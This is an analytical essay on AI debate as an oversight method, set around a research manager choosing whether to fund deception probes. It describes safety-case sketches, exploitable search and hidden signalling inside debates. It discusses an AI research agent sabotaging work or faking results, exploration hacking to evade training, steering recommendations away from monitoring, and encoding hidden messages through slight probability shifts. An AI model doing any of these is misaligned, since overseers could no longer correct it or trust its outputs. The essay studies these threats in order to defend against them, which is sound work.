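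The filter works only if its false acceptance rate is low compared with the share of claims that are true. If only two of the 100 claims were true, fewer than a quarter of the accepted claims would be true. Biases that judges share could also raise the false acceptance rate without anyone noticing.

Even a reliable filter will distort a research programme if the manager funds only what passes, because claims with short, robust arguments pass more easily than claims that rest on long experience. Over time she would collect agendas that are easy to argue for and might miss some of the best ones.

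### An invented debate about the probes

Suppose the manager must decide whether six people should spend two years extending the deception probes. She asks whether the probes will still detect deception in models trained with 100 times the compute. Alice answers yes and Bob answers no.

Alice begins with the present and says that the probes caught 368 of 400 deceptive answers (92%) in the largest available model, on a test that nobody had used to build them. Bob disputes that the test was unused and gives the judge the test answers and the probes' training data. The judge compares the two files and finds that 120 of the 400 answers appear in both. The probes caught 119 of these but only 249 of the other 280 (89%). Alice needed at least 90% on an unseen test, so this sub-claim is false.

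Bob has now won under the 2018 rules. But the manager still has to decide what the six people should do, so she lets the debate continue from the corrected figure.

Bob argues that the probes may respond to hesitant wording instead of deception, in which case detection will fall if larger models lie more smoothly. Alice replies that the probes use the model's activations, not its text, and Bob answers that activations also reflect wording. No existing record settles the point, so the judge asks for a test. Alice proposes a two-week one that uses 200 new lies in plain, confident language and 200 honest answers in hesitant language, all from existing models. She predicts that the probes will catch at least 80% of the lies, with few false alarms, and Bob predicts that they will catch at most 50%. They agree beforehand that a result in between would leave the question open.

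Finally, Bob says that a model with 100 times the compute might deceive in a way no current model does. He can't describe the deception, and Alice can't rule it out. Neither can name a test that anyone could finish before the funding decision, so the judge records the question as unresolved.

| Result of the debate | What the manager can conclude | What she cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The refuted sub-claim | The 92% figure is unreliable, and the rate on new answers was 89%. | The probes' true rate is below 90%. With 280 answers, the margin of error is about four points either way. |
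| The proposed experiment | Two weeks of work could show whether the probes depend on wording. | Probes that pass will also work in much larger models. |
| The unresolved remainder | Neither debater produced evidence that settles whether larger models will deceive in new ways. | Such deception is likely, or unlikely. |

Bob's victory also doesn't show that "no" is the right answer to the original question. He found an error in Alice's argument, but the probes may still work for reasons she presented badly. The debate doesn't show that the rest of her report is correct either, since neither debater examined most of it.

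The two-week experiment is worth running only if somebody can finish it in time and its result could change whether the manager funds the project. She should not wait for both debaters to agree on a test. Two copies of one model may expect the same result, and the one that expects to lose will then object to the test. As the judge, she has to decide for herself which result would change her mind.

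### A safety case for an AI research agent

Buhl and colleagues apply debate to the larger question of whether a company can safely let an AI system do research on AI. They sketch a safety case, which sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a given setting. The system they consider is somewhat more capable than people, and their main worry is that it might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

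In the proposed setting, one copy of the system advises the developers and cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre, where it does one or two weeks of human labour in, say, 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which makes it harder for the system to coordinate harmful actions over a long period. The safety argument rests on four key claims.

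1. **Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.** Play must be close to an equilibrium, so that neither debater could gain much by playing differently. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. The sketch requires evidence that this has not happened, and nobody yet knows how to get it reliably.

2. **A system that plays well gives mostly correct answers.** Since people can't check the answers directly, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every argument and counter-argument and asks for a judgement on every path. Debate has to reach nearly the same answers as this procedure, and the procedure has to be right about most questions.

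3. **The error rate stays low while the system is in use.** The developers keep submitting its answers and actions to debate, and they regularly retrain it on the verdicts.

4. **The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.** Successful sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, and the system must be very unlikely to complete that many before the reset.

The second claim depends on good human input. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training but worry about systematic ones. They suggest trial debates on questions with known answers. However, the results might not carry over to other questions, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. They count this among the hardest parts of the safety case and don't think anyone could build a strong argument on the sketch with current techniques.

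As an extra check, a specially trained copy of the system debates whether the finished paper is accurate, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every one of several debates. Suppose a false paper passes a single debate 20% of the time and a sound paper passes 95% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the false paper passes five debates out of five about 0.03% of the time, and the sound paper about 77% of the time. But if the debates share a bias that favors the false paper, it could pass all five.

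Errors are tolerable in what the sketch calls a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions do little damage. The worst loss from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, has to be small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision wastes at most one working day and retraining follows every 50 decisions, the team can lose at most 50 days between retrainings. Choosing the probes commits six people for two years, or about 3,000 working days, so that one decision could waste 60 times as much.

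A choice of research direction fits this tolerance poorly in other ways too. The sketch covers tasks that would take people 5 to 15 days and excludes questions that involve value judgements, although the advisory copy may help developers set priorities. Buhl and colleagues also say that research taste and research plans may be hard to defend by deductive argument.

The manager could reduce the stakes by funding the probes for three months at a time. A wrong decision would then waste at most about 375 working days before the next review. However, the sketch retrains the system on debate verdicts without waiting to see how the research turns out. If the debate misses an error in the first quarter, it will probably miss it again in the second. A consistent bias could therefore push every review in the same direction, even if each decision looks reasonable.

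### Choosing among defensible answers

Such a bias can survive even when every statement in every debate is true. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the work of UK AISI's alignment team, Pfau (2025) described a model that gives only reasonable answers but systematically hides one direction of research. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from the same team, calls this the exploitable search problem. When a question has many good answers, a system rewarded for good answers can choose among them to serve an aim of its own.

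Suppose that at each of eight quarterly reviews, three next steps are equally defensible, and the system always recommends the one that keeps the team away from a certain kind of monitoring. Random choices would produce this record once in 6,561 times, so the manager could detect the bias if she had thought of it beforehand. If she looks for patterns only afterwards, she will find something suspicious in almost any eight choices.

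*Unexploitable search* proposes a game that doesn't require anyone to guess the hidden aim. Bob secretly labels some possible answers "evil", and Alice then gives her answer. Bob wins only if her answer carries the label and he can produce an unlabelled one that is about equally good.

Suppose there are four equally good research plans. If Alice always recommends the first, Bob can label it and offer the second, so he wins every time. If Alice is unpredictable, Bob does best by choosing three plans at random to label. Alice also does best by choosing at random, which wins her a quarter of the games and prevents her from using her choice to pursue a hidden aim. The post also assumes that every harmful answer has a harmless one nearby that scores about as well. Under that assumption, at least half of Alice's random choices will be harmless.

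A commenter found this result unattractive because it would give a system that otherwise always chooses harmless answers a reason to choose harmful ones half the time. The reply was that Bob has a huge number of possible labels, most of them unrelated to safety, and that the game would mainly make it hard to serve the same hidden aim across many questions, though preventing almost all harmful choices would take a very strong assumption. The game might therefore help with a long series of small decisions, but it offers much less protection for one large decision.

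Another objection concerned the example of advice that leaves something out. If the judge compares two pieces of advice and only one mentions the overlooked experiment, she will prefer that one, provided she can see why the experiment matters. Ordinary debate would then be enough, because Bob could win by pointing out the omission. According to the reply, this fails in some cases, such as when the model has a good answer but can't easily find an explanation people would recognise, or when the harm emerges only over many steps.

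An alternative, also suggested in the comments, is to penalise the system for departing too far from what a capable person would do next. This would directly discourage strange choices, but it needs human examples and could hold the system back on tasks where it is better than people.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study the same freedom inside a debate. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but she also comes to believe that neglect was the cause, which she was not asked to decide and nobody tested.

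In the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice states a probability at each step, she can signal a hidden message by moving every probability slightly up or down. Let K measure how strongly errors in individual answers can affect the procedure's result. When K = 1, shifts smaller than 1/2,400 barely change her chance of winning. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, until she has conveyed the whole message. With shifts that small, she would need millions of steps to convey much.

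As a defence, Holland and colleagues let Bob also challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. A window of 256 steps catches a steady shift of 1/2,400. An Alice who shifts her probabilities then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time. Longer windows catch smaller shifts but give the judge more to check. This defence works against a steady numerical bias, but it doesn't stop Alice from choosing which true evidence to present, which is the more serious problem for a research manager.

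### What defenders and critics think now

Irving was cautious about debate in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said of scalable oversight that "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale", and that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution. The safety case sketch, which he co-wrote a year earlier, had been optimistic that prover-estimator debate could avoid them. He also said current models can manage only a couple of turns of debate before their accuracy decays, whereas people can argue for hours. Present experiments may therefore reveal little about the behavior of much stronger debaters.

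Irving expects obfuscated arguments to threaten any method in which AI systems help supervise AI systems, including amplification, so he doesn't regard them as a reason to replace debate with a rival method.

One of Irving's reasons for hope is an example from politics. Robert Moses, a New York official, drafted bills with trick clauses that gave him power, and legislators noticed only after passing them. Irving thinks the trick would have failed if a second Moses had been working against the first. The example supports using debate to catch checkable errors, because an opponent could have pointed to the clause in the bill. It is less reassuring about an adviser who leaves out a whole direction of research, since the opponent would have to think of it independently.

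Pfau defends the approach as a middle course between relying on tests alone, which can't cover every situation, and proving that a model behaves safely on every input, which looks too hard. He would settle for a proof that honest play is best at equilibrium and evidence that training has reached that equilibrium. He also values safety cases because they split a broad claim into separate problems that many researchers can work on at once. Holland and colleagues object that a correct verdict is too narrow a goal, and want overseers to examine what else a debate has conveyed.

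A manager may not need debate for some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on AI systems that tackled ten alignment failures, all of which public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. It lists as a limitation that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A manager would most want debate's help with that kind of research, but debate's assumptions are weakest there.

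Irving, a co-author of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expects this difference to matter more as systems improve. Developers usually notice a mistake in capabilities research because it produces a weak model, and they try again, but a mistake in alignment research may stay hidden until a powerful system does serious harm. He acknowledged in the interview that others disagree, because they expect the same supervision failures to slow capabilities progress too.

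His new organisation, Resolution, plans to divide its effort among learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and the study of model personas, because he does not know which will work. He said he would not abandon the rest even if one area made strong progress, partly because extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns. A manager who spreads her budget this way could use a debate to adjust the shares, and a wrong verdict would misdirect only part of the money.
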